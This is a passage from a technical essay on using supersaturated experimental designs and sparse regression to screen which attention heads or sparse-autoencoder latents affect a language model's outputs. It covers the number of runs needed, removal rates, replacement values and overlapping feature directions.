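holds for every set of at most k factors and all coefficients aⱼ on that set. The middle term is the average squared change in the response that these coefficients produce. In an orthogonal design it equals Σaⱼ², so a small δₖ means that any few effects leave a trace of about the size they would leave in an orthogonal design. If δₖ is 1, some combination of k effects may leave no trace at all. This happens at k = 4 in the six-run design, where equal coefficients for A, B, C and D cancel in every run.

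Two rival explanations with k factors each can differ in 2k coefficients, so the design has to behave well for sets larger than k. Candes and Tao cite an earlier result that the exact-fit method recovers every set of k effects without error if there is no noise and δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1. With noise of standard deviation s, they prove under a similar condition that the squared errors of the Dantzig selector's coefficients very probably add up to no more than

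C² · 2 ln(d) · k s²/n,

with C close to 4 in favorable cases. An analyst who knew the active set in advance would have an error of about ks²/n. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of active factors, and only logarithmically with the total number. But for 1,024 factors it is about 222 times the error with the active set known, so it says little about how accurate any particular experiment will be.

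Checking whether a given design satisfies restricted isometry is impractical at this scale, again because there are too many sets to check. But Candes and Tao report that random matrices with normally distributed entries satisfy their condition with overwhelming probability for k up to the order of n/ln(d/n). This partly answers Anscombe's objection that a random design is a gamble, since with 300 runs two columns have almost no chance of being identical. Stallrich and colleagues say, however, that random designs generally perform poorly in the small experiments typical of the supersaturated literature.

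Even with a good design, effects that are too small cannot be recovered. To exclude inactive factors, λ has to exceed their largest chance correlation with the noise, which is roughly s√(2 ln(d − k)/n). Active factors with coefficients below that level are excluded too. Suppose each run tests a network on 100 fresh questions and accuracy is near 50 per cent, so that s is 5 points. With 1,024 heads and 300 runs, the level is about 1.1 points for a coefficient, or 2.1 points for a main effect. With 75 runs, it is 4.3 points for a main effect. A head's effect must be well above this level to be detected reliably. Using four times as many questions in each run would halve the level.

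### How many runs

Wainwright worked out how these requirements combine when each entry of the design is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The Lasso recovers all the signs with a probability that approaches one, as the problem grows, if

n > 2k ln(d − k) + k + 1,

and if λ and the smallest effect are suitable. If n is below this threshold by any fixed proportion, the probability approaches zero whatever the value of λ. The table gives the threshold for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and the latents of Gemma-2-2B.

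| Active features | Runs for 1,024 heads | Runs for 425,984 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 136 |
| 20 | 298 | 539 |
| 100 | 1,467 | 2,693 |

Removing the heads one at a time takes 1,025 runs, including one with the network intact. With five active heads, the threshold is less than a tenth of that. But with 100 active heads, the threshold is higher than the number of heads, so a supersaturated design saves no runs by this standard. The break-even point is about 69 active heads, or 7 per cent of the total.

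The number of runs needed depends far more on the number of active features than on the total number. There are 416 times as many latents as heads, but for the same number of active features, testing the latents takes less than twice as many runs. Even with 1,000 active latents, it would take about 27,000 runs, a sixteenth as many as removing each latent individually. Most of the potential reduction in runs therefore comes from testing latents, provided that the number of active ones doesn't grow with the dictionary.

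Wainwright checked the formula by simulation with 128, 256 and 512 factors, using 200 trials for each point. The success rate rose steeply from zero around the predicted threshold, and more steeply for larger problems. However, he used fairly large active sets, so the predicted threshold was close to or above the number of factors. The simulations therefore support the formula when there are about as many runs as factors, or more, but they do not test it for strongly supersaturated designs, such as a few hundred runs for a thousand factors.

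The formula also assumes that the process generating the runs sets each factor independently. If the process makes some factors vary together, more runs may be necessary. In Wainwright's general result, the number of runs known to be sufficient has a leading term at least 1/ε² times as large, where ε is the margin in the irrepresentable condition. With a margin of ½, that term is at least four times as large.

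If the number of runs is a fixed fraction of the number of factors, d, exact recovery without noise is possible for active sets that are also a fixed fraction of d. With noise, the Lasso can recover only sets of the order of d/ln(d). Even when a network is tested on the same questions in every run, the noise-free theory applies only if the factors' effects add up exactly.

### What simulations of small designs show

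Rules of thumb from simulations are less strict. Weese and colleagues cite Marley and Woods (2010), who recommend at least three runs per active factor and fewer than two factors per run. Simulations by Weese and colleagues supported the three-to-one ratio and showed performance declining gradually as the number of factors per run increased. Candes and Tao suggest that five or six runs per active factor are generally enough in practice.

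For 1,024 heads and 300 runs, these rules give very different limits on the number of active heads. Coherence guarantees recovery of two with a typical random design, while Wainwright's threshold allows 20. Requiring five or six runs per active head allows 50 to 60, and requiring three allows 100, although this design has 3.4 factors per run and so exceeds the limit on factors per run. The limits differ partly because the rules use different standards of success. Wainwright's threshold is for getting every sign right with no false positives. Marley and Woods based their rules on the share of active factors that the analysis finds, in designs with 22 to 26 factors. There is no good reason to expect a ratio from designs of that size to hold for a thousand heads, because the number of runs needed per active factor grows with the logarithm of the total number of factors.

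Simulations usually report power, the share of active factors that the analysis finds, and the type 1 error rate, the share of inactive factors that it selects. Weese and colleagues varied the threshold for dropping small coefficients after applying the Dantzig selector. The ranges below cover their simulated scenarios.

| Coefficients kept | Power | Type 1 error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All that are not zero | 75–99% | 50–75% |
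| At least a tenth of the largest | 60–99% | 10–40% |
| At least one standard deviation of the noise | 50–99% | 0–25% |

The last rule has the fewest false positives, but it requires knowing the noise level, which an experimenter normally can't estimate from a supersaturated design. When no factors were active, the middle rule selected between 37 and 78 per cent of them, depending on the design. The largest coefficient is then itself noise, so a tenth of it is a very low threshold. Weese and colleagues advise analysts to plot the coefficients over the whole range of penalties and look for a few that stand out. An experimenter who screens many behaviors of a network would need a way to automate that judgment.

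Error rates that look tolerable for 24 factors are much less tolerable for 1,024. Suppose five of 1,024 heads are active and the analysis finds all five, with a type 1 error rate of 10 per cent. It also selects about 102 inactive heads, so about 95 per cent of the heads it selects are inactive. Draguljić and colleagues report this share separately, as the false discovery rate. The list might still be useful, since it contains all five active heads and is about a tenth as long as the original, but it should not be read as a list of causes.

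Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025), in *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, compared ways of choosing λ and the number of factors in the model. Cross-validation fits the model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. They simulated 250 sets of responses for each case, using designs with 24 factors in 14 runs, 26 in 12 and 22 in 18. The Lasso with five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the runs at a time, had the lowest power. Holding out one run at a time gave the Lasso the highest power of any method but also the most false positives. The best compromises were the Gauss-Lasso and a search over subsets of factors that held out one run at a time.

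Every method in that comparison had its highest power with three active factors, each with a coefficient three times the noise. Power was lower with six active factors, even though their coefficients were twice as large. The design with the fewest runs and the most factors had the lowest power. The criterion used to construct the design made little difference, which agrees with the earlier simulations that Stallrich and colleagues describe.

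In a larger example from Han and colleagues, with 80 factors of which five are active, the Lasso with cross-validation typically selects about 19 factors, so at least 14 of those are false positives. Wainwright's result holds for a suitable λ, but cross-validation selects the λ that predicts best, which is often smaller. A larger λ removes false positives but starts to lose active factors, so Han and colleagues collect the runs in several rounds.

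Small choices in the software can also change such results. Young, Weese and colleagues (2023) repeated published simulations of the Gauss-Dantzig selector in *A Graphical Comparison of Screening Designs using Support Recovery Probabilities*, using either 12 or 100 candidate values of the tuning parameter. The number of values did not affect the comparison between designs for 22 factors in 18 runs, with three active factors whose effects were five times the noise. It reversed which of two designs looked better for 26 factors in 12 runs, with six active factors whose effects were three times the noise. They recommend plotting the probability of finding exactly the right set of active factors against the tuning parameter, so that a comparison of designs doesn't depend on one way of choosing that parameter.

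The same calculation can show that an experiment is not worth running. Stallrich and colleagues note that a design for 100 factors in two runs can be optimal under UE(s²) and still have no statistical value. The experimenter needs more runs or a less ambitious aim if the probability of recovering the signs is close to zero for every λ, given the smallest effect of interest and a plausible number of active factors.

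### When the signs are known in advance

In the six-run design, the correlation between A and B is −1/3, and recovery failed when both had positive effects. Reversing the signs in one column would make the correlation positive, and two positive effects would then be recoverable. An experimenter who knows the direction of every effect can do this for the whole design by coding each factor so that its effect is positive, then looking for columns with positive correlations.

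Stallrich and colleagues proved that small positive correlations are then better than none, for nearly all values of λ. They considered an ideal design in which every pair of columns has the same correlation c. If all k active effects are positive, the Lasso shrinks each active coefficient by

λ/(1 + c(k − 1))

instead of λ, because active factors that tend to be high together reinforce one another. With four active factors and a correlation of 0.14, the shrinkage is 0.70λ, so an active factor is less likely to drop out.

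The drawback is that inactive factors are now correlated with active ones, which shifts the inactive factors' coefficients toward positive values. A coefficient can enter the model by being too high or too low, and a small positive shift makes the first more likely and the second less likely. At c = 0 these changes cancel, so a slight positive correlation brings a gain with almost no harm. At larger correlations the harm outweighs the gain. The best correlation was 0.14 for ten factors in ten runs, about 0.04 for ten factors in nine runs, and about 0.045 for 20 factors in 14 runs, with three to five active factors in each case. If the signs are unknown, positive correlations help some combinations of signs and harm others, and zero correlation appears to be best overall.

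No supersaturated design has exactly equal correlations of this ideal size, but a computer can search for designs that come close. For 20 factors in 14 runs with five active, Stallrich and colleagues found that three designs based on known signs performed about equally well, and all were much more likely to recover the signs than a UE(s²)-optimal design. For ten factors in nine runs with five active, the UE(s²)-optimal design had almost no chance of recovering them. Weese and colleagues found a similar advantage for a sign-based design when they used the Dantzig selector for the analysis. The advantage disappeared when the signs were unknown, but the sign-based design still did no worse than the conventional one.

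Drug screening is a case where the direction is known. In *Large Row-Constrained Supersaturated Designs for High-throughput Screening*, Smucker, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for compounds that inhibit an enzyme, so only reductions in its activity mattered. They mixed several compounds in each well of a laboratory plate and analyzed the results with the Lasso. Their simulations used 96 wells and 144 compounds, one of which was active. In real experiments, the method identified an inhibitor of an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

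The simulations also limited the number of compounds in each well, because a well can hold only so many. Limits above 60 or 70 made no measurable difference, and even with five or ten compounds per well, the analysis reliably found a large enough effect. This is encouraging for ablation, where an experimenter may not want to remove half the network at once. But the simulated effects were up to twice the noise, the comparison assumed a known noise level, and finding one active compound is the easiest case.

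The sign of an effect is harder to know for ablations. If the intact network answers every question correctly, removing a head from it cannot raise its score. But a main effect is an average over networks with other heads missing, and removing the head might help some of those. For a latent in the last layer, an experimenter can find the likely sign without an ablation by calculating how the latent's direction contributes to the gap between two candidate words. Features in earlier layers also act through later layers, and this calculation leaves out those effects.

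Gradients could also supply the signs, although some would be wrong because a gradient describes only a very small change. Weese and colleagues report that knowing only some of the signs correctly still improves power, so even an imperfect guess might help. Nobody appears to have tested this on a network, but a test would take little work. An experimenter could compare the gradients' signs with those of a few dozen measured ablation effects before using them to build a design.

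## What the estimated effect of a feature means

In a design that removes several features per run, each coefficient is a feature's average effect across networks that are missing other features too. Even a perfectly recovered coefficient therefore does not describe the effect of removing only that feature from the network. The coefficient also depends on how many features the experimenter removes at once and on what replaces them.

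### An average over damaged networks

Suppose the experimenter removes each feature with probability q, independently for every feature in every run. This is one of two schemes that Bair and colleagues use. The other, which they found more stable, removes each attention head in about the same number of runs.

Write f(T) for the network's score when the set of features T is missing. In the runs without feature i, a random set T of other features is missing as well, and the same goes for the runs that keep feature i. Because the choices are independent, T has the same distribution in both groups. The mean score with feature i in place minus the mean score without it therefore has the expected value

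Eᵢ(q) = Σ q^t (1 − q)^(d−1−t) [f(T) − f(T ∪ {i})],

where the sum runs over all sets T of the other d − 1 features, and t is the number of features in T. Only the term with T empty describes removal from the intact network. With 1,024 heads and a removal rate of 1/32, that term has a weight of about 8 in a quadrillion, because a typical run removes 32 heads.

Regression estimates the same quantity. Let zᵢ be 1 in the runs where feature i is missing and 0 in the others. Since the columns are independent, the least-squares coefficient of zᵢ approaches Cov(y, zᵢ)/Var(zᵢ) as the number of runs grows. The variance is q(1 − q) and the covariance is −q(1 − q)Eᵢ(q), so the coefficient approaches −Eᵢ(q). This limit holds even when effects don't add up, although the main-effects model then describes the network poorly.

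The same average appears in game theory, where it measures how much a player contributes to a coalition. Here the features left in place form the coalition, and the score is what the coalition achieves. At q = 1/2 every set T has the same weight, and Eᵢ is the Banzhaf value. In a vote, this is the share of coalitions of the other players that a player would turn from losing to winning by joining. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) extends it to other values of q by giving more probable coalitions more weight in the least-squares fit. The paper uses p for the probability that a player joins, so p = 1 − q.

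They also prove that a player's index is the slope of the average outcome with respect to that player's probability of joining. If all features share the removal rate q, and F(q) is the average score at that rate, adding up the slopes gives

E₁(q) + E₂(q) + … + E_d(q) = −F′(q).

An experimenter can read the sum of all the effects from a plot of average score against removal rate before estimating any one of them. If every run at some rate scores zero, all the effects at that rate are zero, and no analysis can recover anything from the data. Averaging a feature's effect over all rates from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley value, a better-known index. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference in score between the intact network and the network with every feature removed.

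### Backups and necessary parts

Suppose a network answers a question correctly if either feature A or feature B is in place. Removing A from the intact network changes nothing, because B is enough. A matters only in the fraction q of runs where B is missing, so its average effect is q. If the network needs both features, removing A from the intact network makes the answer wrong. But in the runs without B, the answer is already wrong and removing A has no effect, so the average effect of A is 1 − q.

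The table extends this to larger groups, with a correct answer worth 1 and a wrong answer worth 0. Marichal and Mathonet use the two-of-three case, a majority vote, as an example.

| The network needs | Effect of each feature | Intact network | q = 1/32 | q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | q | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Both of two | 1 − q | 1 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Any two of three | 2q(1 − q) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
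| Any one of five | q⁴ | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.06 |
| All five | (1 − q)⁴ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

A feature with a full backup has the same effect at q = 1/2 as a feature the network can't do without. The two are easy to tell apart at q = 1/32, but the backup is then very hard to detect. In the invented pair of heads from the first section, removing head A lowers the score by 2 points in the intact network, and by an average of 3.2 points at q = 1/32 and 20.5 points at q = 1/2.

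The right share of features to remove in each run depends on the question. An experimenter who wants to know what the intact network would lose without one feature should remove few others at the same time, but finding every feature that can do a job, including the backups, requires runs in which the other candidates are missing.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) compared the two kinds of effect in an image classifier with 22,720 convolution filters, the small pattern detectors that such networks apply across an image. They fitted a linear model to 100,000 runs, each with a random 5 per cent of the filters set to zero, and used it to predict the output for new random sets of the same size. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. Predictions from single removals, the best of the alternatives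 they tried, reached only 0.34.

This experiment used more than four runs per filter, so it was not supersaturated. It also doesn't show that averaged effects are better for every purpose, because the test used the same kind of joint removal as the fit. The estimates did carry over to slightly heavier removal, though still far short of removing half the filters. For a smaller classifier, with a model fitted at 10 per cent removal, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when 12.5 per cent of the filters were removed, and to 0.68 at 15 per cent.

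### How many features to remove at once

Estimated effects are most precise at q = 1/2. If the responses have variance s², the variance of an estimated effect in N runs is about s²/(Nq(1 − q)). This is 4s²/N at q = 1/2 and 33s²/N at q = 1/32, so q = 1/32 needs about eight times as many runs for the same precision. In 300 runs, each head is missing 150 times at q = 1/2 and about nine times at q = 1/32.

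Light removal also seldom tests a backup. At q = 1/32, three out of four experiments with 300 runs would never remove a given pair of heads together. For the invented pair, the estimated effect of head A would be near 2 points in those experiments and near 6 in most of the others, even with no noise from the questions. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average to the correct value of 3.2, but a single experiment would rarely produce it.

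Heavy removal may stop the network from working. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal heads" that many tasks depend on. Removing one such head, in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy by an average of 81 points on two math benchmarks and 63 points on two coding benchmarks. On math problems, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one of the coding benchmarks, it wrote a function to test for prime numbers whatever the task was.

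Removing another head in the same layer lowered the math score just as much. If the model needs both of these universal heads, only the quarter of runs that keep both at q = 1/2 can provide any information about its other math heads. A head whose removal lowers the score by 20 points when both universal heads are in place then has an average effect of at most 5 points. At q = 1/32, 94 per cent of runs keep both, and the average effect is about 19 points. Bair and colleagues drop the universal heads from their results afterwards. An experimenter who knew in advance which heads were universal could instead leave them in place in every run.

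*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which studies language models that exchange internal states instead of text, uses a low removal rate. Each of its 200 runs sets about 5 per cent of the 1,152 attention heads to zero and uses 100 questions. About 58 heads are therefore missing in each run, and each head is missing from about ten runs. The analysis subtracts the intact network's score from every response before applying the Lasso, but the coefficients still aren't effects on the intact network, because the model's free constant absorbs the subtraction. The paper calls the additive model "a ranking heuristic", which fairly describes what these data can support.

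Independent removal controls only the average number of missing features, so some runs will lose many more. A row-constrained design sets a maximum for every run, like the limit on compounds per well in the drug screening by Smucker and colleagues. Their algorithm starts with a random table that meets the limit. It then changes single entries, or swaps two entries within a run, whenever this lowers UE(s²) and keeps the run within the limit. It stops when no change helps, and they keep the best table from 100 random starts.

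A tight limit makes the columns unbalanced, which raises UE(s²) and lowers precision. For a network, the limit would guard against breakdown but also change the effect that the experiment estimates, since each feature would be removed alongside fewer others.

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, study designs that activate exactly k factors in every run, and use them to choose the components of a prompt for a language model. They try to activate every factor in the same number of runs, and every pair of factors together in the same number of runs. However, if every run removes exactly k features, the data determine the differences between the effects but not their common level, as with features A to D in the six-run design.

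When every run removes k features, the runs without feature i are missing k − 1 others, while the runs with it are missing k others. If effects add up and the sets are random, the difference in means therefore estimates the effect of feature i minus the average effect of the other features. Subtracting this average matters little when most features do nothing, but matters more if removing a typical feature does some damage. Shah and colleagues also remove a fixed share of filters in each run, so their runs determine the filters' effects only relative to one another. Varying the number removed from run to run avoids this problem.

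### What takes the feature's place

The score f(T) is undefined until the experimenter chooses a replacement for the missing features. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over some reference inputs and its variation around that average. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation.

In the first study of *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He selected 12 MLP neurons by how much zeroing them hurt the model's performance. Setting all 12 to zero at the last position of the prompt lowered the margin (the score of the correct option minus that of the other) by 27 per cent. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

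These 12 neurons looked important when Yavuz set them to zero, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed the margin by 1 per cent or less. Using their average values over other questions had just as little effect. The zeroing results had passed the usual checks. Yavuz measured all 4,096 combinations of the neurons for each question, and the sum of the single effects accounted for 99 per cent of the variation. The same neuron was the strongest for every question, and zeroing all 12 on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24 per cent.

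The reason is that these neurons hardly vary. A typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's mean on the other questions. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry anything specific to a question.

A screening experiment that replaces neurons' values with zeros would list these 12 neurons as active, and one that uses values from other questions would not. Both results would be correct, because zeros test whether the network depends on a signal at all, while swapped values test whether it depends on how the signal varies between questions. The replacement value therefore decides the result here, whereas the removal rate among the 12 makes little difference because their effects add up almost perfectly.

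Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input, or it can "spoof" the rest of the network by supplying wrong or contradictory information. To measure only the deletion, they search for the constant value that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that doesn't depend on the input can do less damage on average, because the average damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and the best constant does at least as well as that average.

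They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median attention head or MLP block, replacing its output with the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33 per cent as much as using its mean, and 18 per cent as much as using values taken from other inputs. On that task, most of the apparent importance of a typical component under the usual methods came from the replacement values, not from the lost information.

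Choosing replacement values is harder when many features are removed at once. The best constant for one feature depends on which others are missing, so an experimenter would have to search for new constants in every run or accept ones that work reasonably well across many random sets of missing features. Using values from other inputs is also a problem, because if each missing feature gets its value from a different question, the network receives a mixture that no real question would produce. Taking all the values in a run from the same question removes some of the contradictions, but not those between the replaced features and the ones left in place.

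Zero is a more natural replacement value for an SAE latent than for a head or neuron, because most latents are zero on most inputs, while a head or neuron may never output zero in normal use. Setting a head or neuron to zero can therefore leave it in the computation with an unusual value, which is why Shah and colleagues remark that ablation "is not removal". The estimated effects then measure the network's response to that value.

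### Error in a deterministic network

A network with no randomness in its settings gives the same answers every time, apart from small differences caused by rounding. In a second experiment, which used low-precision arithmetic, Yavuz repeated some interventions with a different batch size and found discrepancies of up to half a logit, the unit in which he measured margins.

Repeating a run exactly is therefore almost useless. The standard test for lack of fit also fails, because it compares a model's errors with the scatter between repeated runs. When that scatter is zero, even the smallest departure from additivity looks significant.

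Two main sources of error remain, and the random choice of donor question adds another if the replacement values come from other inputs. One of the main sources is the choice of questions. If every run uses the same 100 questions, the scores are exact for those questions but uncertain for any others. Yavuz resampled his ten questions to see how much the result depended on them, and got a 95 per cent interval of 26 to 30 per cent for the fall in the margin.

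The other is lack of fit, the gap between f(T) and the main-effects model's prediction. This gap is fixed for any given set of missing features, but when the sets are chosen at random it varies from run to run like noise. Bair and colleagues treat interactions between heads as noise of this kind, assuming that the separate effects dominate when performance is close to normal. Removing half the heads probably takes the network too far from normal performance for that assumption to apply.

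For the invented pair of heads, the additive model is off by 9.25 points in every run at q = 1/2. At q = 1/32 it is typically off by 1.1 points, because the two heads are rarely missing together. With 100 fresh questions per run, the choice of questions adds an error with a standard deviation of up to 5 points. At q = 1/2 the two sources together give a standard deviation of 10.5 points, and using 400 questions per run only reduces this to 9.6. Four times as many different runs with 100 questions each would require the same number of answers and halve the standard error of each effect. The detection limits in the previous section included only the noise from the questions, so they are too low for a network whose features interact strongly.

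### What randomization can support

*Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2018) analyzes factorial experiments without an error term. It treats each experimental unit's outcome under every combination of levels as fixed, so all the randomness comes from randomly assigning units to combinations. The estimated main effects are then unbiased even if the factors interact or affect some units more than others.

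This suits a deterministic network, with questions as the units. In most experiments each unit can receive only one combination, so nobody can observe how an effect varies between units. As a result, Dasgupta and colleagues' variance estimate is too large on average. Using questions as the units avoids this difficulty, because the experimenter can run each question under as many combinations as the budget allows.

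However, their method needs data on all 2ᵈ combinations. Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, analyze designs in which some combinations are missing. In a regular fraction of the full design, the expected estimate is the main effect plus or minus every effect aliased with it, and the confidence interval is for that total. In the seven-feature plan from the first section, the interval for feature 4 would be for its main effect combined with the interaction of features 1 and 2 and several other effects. Assigning the questions at random does not separate these effects. Pashley and Bind also warn that a regression may drop the interactions it cannot estimate, which amounts to assuming they are zero.

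*Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (Chang and Li, 2026) extends the approach to designs with N − 1 factors in N runs, with at least two units for each combination. The extension does not cover supersaturated designs, which have at least N factors in N runs. The paper defines a factor's effect as a comparison among the N combinations in the design. Its estimates are unbiased for that quantity, which can still include interactions.

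The experimenter can also use randomization by drawing the removal sets at random. The difference in means for each feature is then unbiased for Eᵢ(q), averaged over all the designs that could have been drawn. This holds for any number of features and requires neither sparsity nor additivity. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 300 runs at q = 1/2, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which includes the lack of fit. The experimenter would have to count only estimated effects above 4.7 points to keep the chance of any false positive among 1,024 heads at about 5 per cent.

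Anscombe's objection to random balance still applies, because the experimenter has only one design. Randomization doesn't remove the aliasing in that design, but it makes the standard error reflect the typical size of such aliasing. The Lasso can reduce the problem by accounting for the strongest features, though its coefficients are biased.

A randomization test can also use the Lasso to test the hypothesis that removing feature i never changes the score, whichever other features are missing. If so, the responses would have been the same with any other column for feature i. The analyst can redraw that column many times at the same rate, refit the model to the original responses each time, and count how often the coefficient is at least as large as the original coefficient. This works for deterministic outputs and any number of features, as long as the experimenter drew the original column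 independently of the others. It does not work for a computer-optimized design, which is a fixed table with no distribution from which to redraw a column.

Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the feature affects the output of at least some of the damaged networks the design can produce, but the feature may still make no difference to the intact network. This is easy to check for a short list of candidates, because removing each one on its own takes one extra run per feature, plus a run with nothing removed.

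## Whether features can be switched independently

A factorial experiment needs factors that the experimenter can set in any combination. Software can remove any set of features from a network, which meets this requirement, but removing one feature may also change what the others do. The directions of SAE latents are not orthogonal, but this is less of a problem than it seems, because orthogonality in an experimental design refers to the factors' settings across runs, not to the features' directions.

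E(s²) measures the orthogonality of the design, which depends on which runs remove which features. The experimenter controls this orthogonality up to the limit set by the number of runs. The choice of runs does not affect whether the feature directions are orthogonal. These directions are the vectors that features add to the network's activations, and they depend on the network and the dictionary.

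Superposition makes overlap between directions unavoidable, because a space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show that among d directions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more. This is the Welch bound again, with dimensions in place of runs. Unlike the number of runs, which an experimenter can increase, the number of dimensions in a trained network is fixed.

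For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and 24,576 latents in one layer's dictionary, the bound is 0.036. Actual overlaps can be larger. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.10 among the first-layer latents that respond to a single word. Neurons' outputs to the residual stream also overlap. Each layer of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 MLP neurons that all write to the same 2,304 dimensions.

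### What overlapping directions change

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, write the activation that is left when only the latents in a set S are retained as

h(S) = h₀ + Σ cᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents i in S.

Here h₀ contains everything the experiment leaves alone, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Suppose the later layers turn this vector into a score by a linear formula, a + w·h. Then

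score(S) = a + w·h₀ + Σ cᵢ(w·dᵢ).

Each latent adds a fixed amount, cᵢ(w·dᵢ), regardless of which others are present. This amount doesn't depend on the inner products between directions, and neither does the design matrix, which records only which latents were present in each run. If the matrix's columns are orthogonal, regression therefore recovers every amount, even when two directions have a cosine of 0.9. It could also separate two latents with identical directions, as long as some runs remove only one of them.

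The later layers of a real network are not linear, so the effects of switching several features may not add up. Overlap between the features does not by itself determine whether they do. Ma and colleagues found that effects were closer to additive for SAE latents than for rotated coordinates of the same subspace.

Overlap between feature directions changes what it means to remove a feature. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which have a cosine of 0.5, and let the activation be 4d₁ + 2d₂. The reading along a direction is its inner product with the activation.

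| Contributions retained | Reading along d₁ | Reading along d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 4 |
| First only | 4 | 2 |
| Second only | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first contribution halves the reading along d₂, even though the second contribution is unchanged. If the score is the reading along d₂, these four runs give both latents an effect of 2. Both estimates are correct, but the first latent affects the score only because its direction overlaps with the second latent's.

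Later layers don't have to read along d₂. A neuron that reads along (0, 1.15) responds to the second contribution but not to the first. When there are more directions than dimensions, however, linear readings cannot avoid all cross-talk. A threshold can filter out small amounts of it, as Elhage and colleagues showed in their small networks, but it can also create an interaction. For example, a neuron that fires only when the reading along d₂ exceeds 3 would fire if both contributions were present but not if either were missing.

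The shift along d₂ happens every time the first contribution is removed, so no choice of runs can prevent it. Erasing the whole reading along d₁ makes the shift larger, because it subtracts 5d₁ instead of 4d₁. This also removes part of the second contribution and lowers the reading along d₂ to 1.5. Subtracting only the latent's own contribution avoids this extra shift.

### Latents that are silent on the prompt

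Removing a latent has no effect on a prompt where it is inactive at every position, even if it affects the output on other prompts. Checking only the last position is not enough, because a latent that is inactive there may affect the output through an earlier position. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, remove each latent at every position after the first.

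Replacing the latent with its average value is different because it activates the latent on prompts where it was inactive. The experiment then partly measures the effect of switching the latent on.

A latent can be strongly active and still have little effect on the output. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which it continued with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by how well each one's activity predicted the answer over many prompts. Removing the top latent changed the activation four times as much as removing the one ranked 23rd, but it barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

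Removing a latent has no effect on questions where it is inactive, which lowers its average effect over a benchmark. If a latent is active on 5 per cent of the questions, and removing it lowers accuracy on those by 20 points, its overall effect is 1 point. That is below the 2.1-point detection level calculated earlier for 1,024 features in 300 runs. The experimenter can largely fix this by testing each latent on questions where it is active.

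On one short prompt, there may be few enough active features to test without a supersaturated design. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that some public SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M activate only 16 of their 32,768 latents at each position. Seventeen runs are enough to estimate 16 main effects at one position, but the estimates apply only to that prompt.

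A latent can also fail to activate when it should. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's direction can match a property exactly while its encoder never activates when the property is present. Removing such a latent has no effect even if the network relies on the property, and using different runs or different questions will not reveal that reliance.

### Features computed from earlier features

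*The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a transformer as a causal graph, in which setting a component's value makes it independent of everything earlier. A removed feature therefore stays removed whatever else is missing. But the network still computes the value of a feature left in place, so that value can change when earlier features are missing.

Switching off one feature often changes which features are active in the next layer. Li zeroed single latents in five public pairs of sparse autoencoders, each pair covering two successive layers. The set of active latents in the next layer changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the set accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in the next layer's latent values.

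The figures are partly due to these SAEs keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents and setting the rest to zero, so a tiny change in score can switch a latent on or off. In a pair of SAEs without that rule, the latents that switched accounted for only 5 per cent of the change. Li also built a method that predicted the switching well, cutting the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 in one pair. But it was worse at predicting the model's output on a grammar task, because the switched latents corresponded to a larger change in the activation than the model had made.

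Causal order also limits what an experimenter can learn from the scores. Suppose latent B in a later layer is active only when latent A in an earlier layer is, and the score is 3 if B is active and 0 if not. The score is then 3 with both in place and 0 if either is removed. A and B have the same effect at every removal rate, so no choice of runs can show from the scores which comes first. To find out, the experimenter needs a third setting for B that holds it at its normal value. If removing A then leaves the score at 3, A affects the score only through B.

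B's value also has to be recomputed in every run, because when A is missing, B is already inactive. Subtracting the contribution B makes in the intact network would then push the activation too far in the opposite direction.

The simplest fix is to test one layer at a time. The latents of one layer cannot influence each other during a single pass through the network, because the encoder computes them all from the same layer's activations. They can influence each other when the model generates several words, because each new word becomes part of the input. Testing one layer at a time also requires a separate experiment for each layer and misses backup features in other layers.

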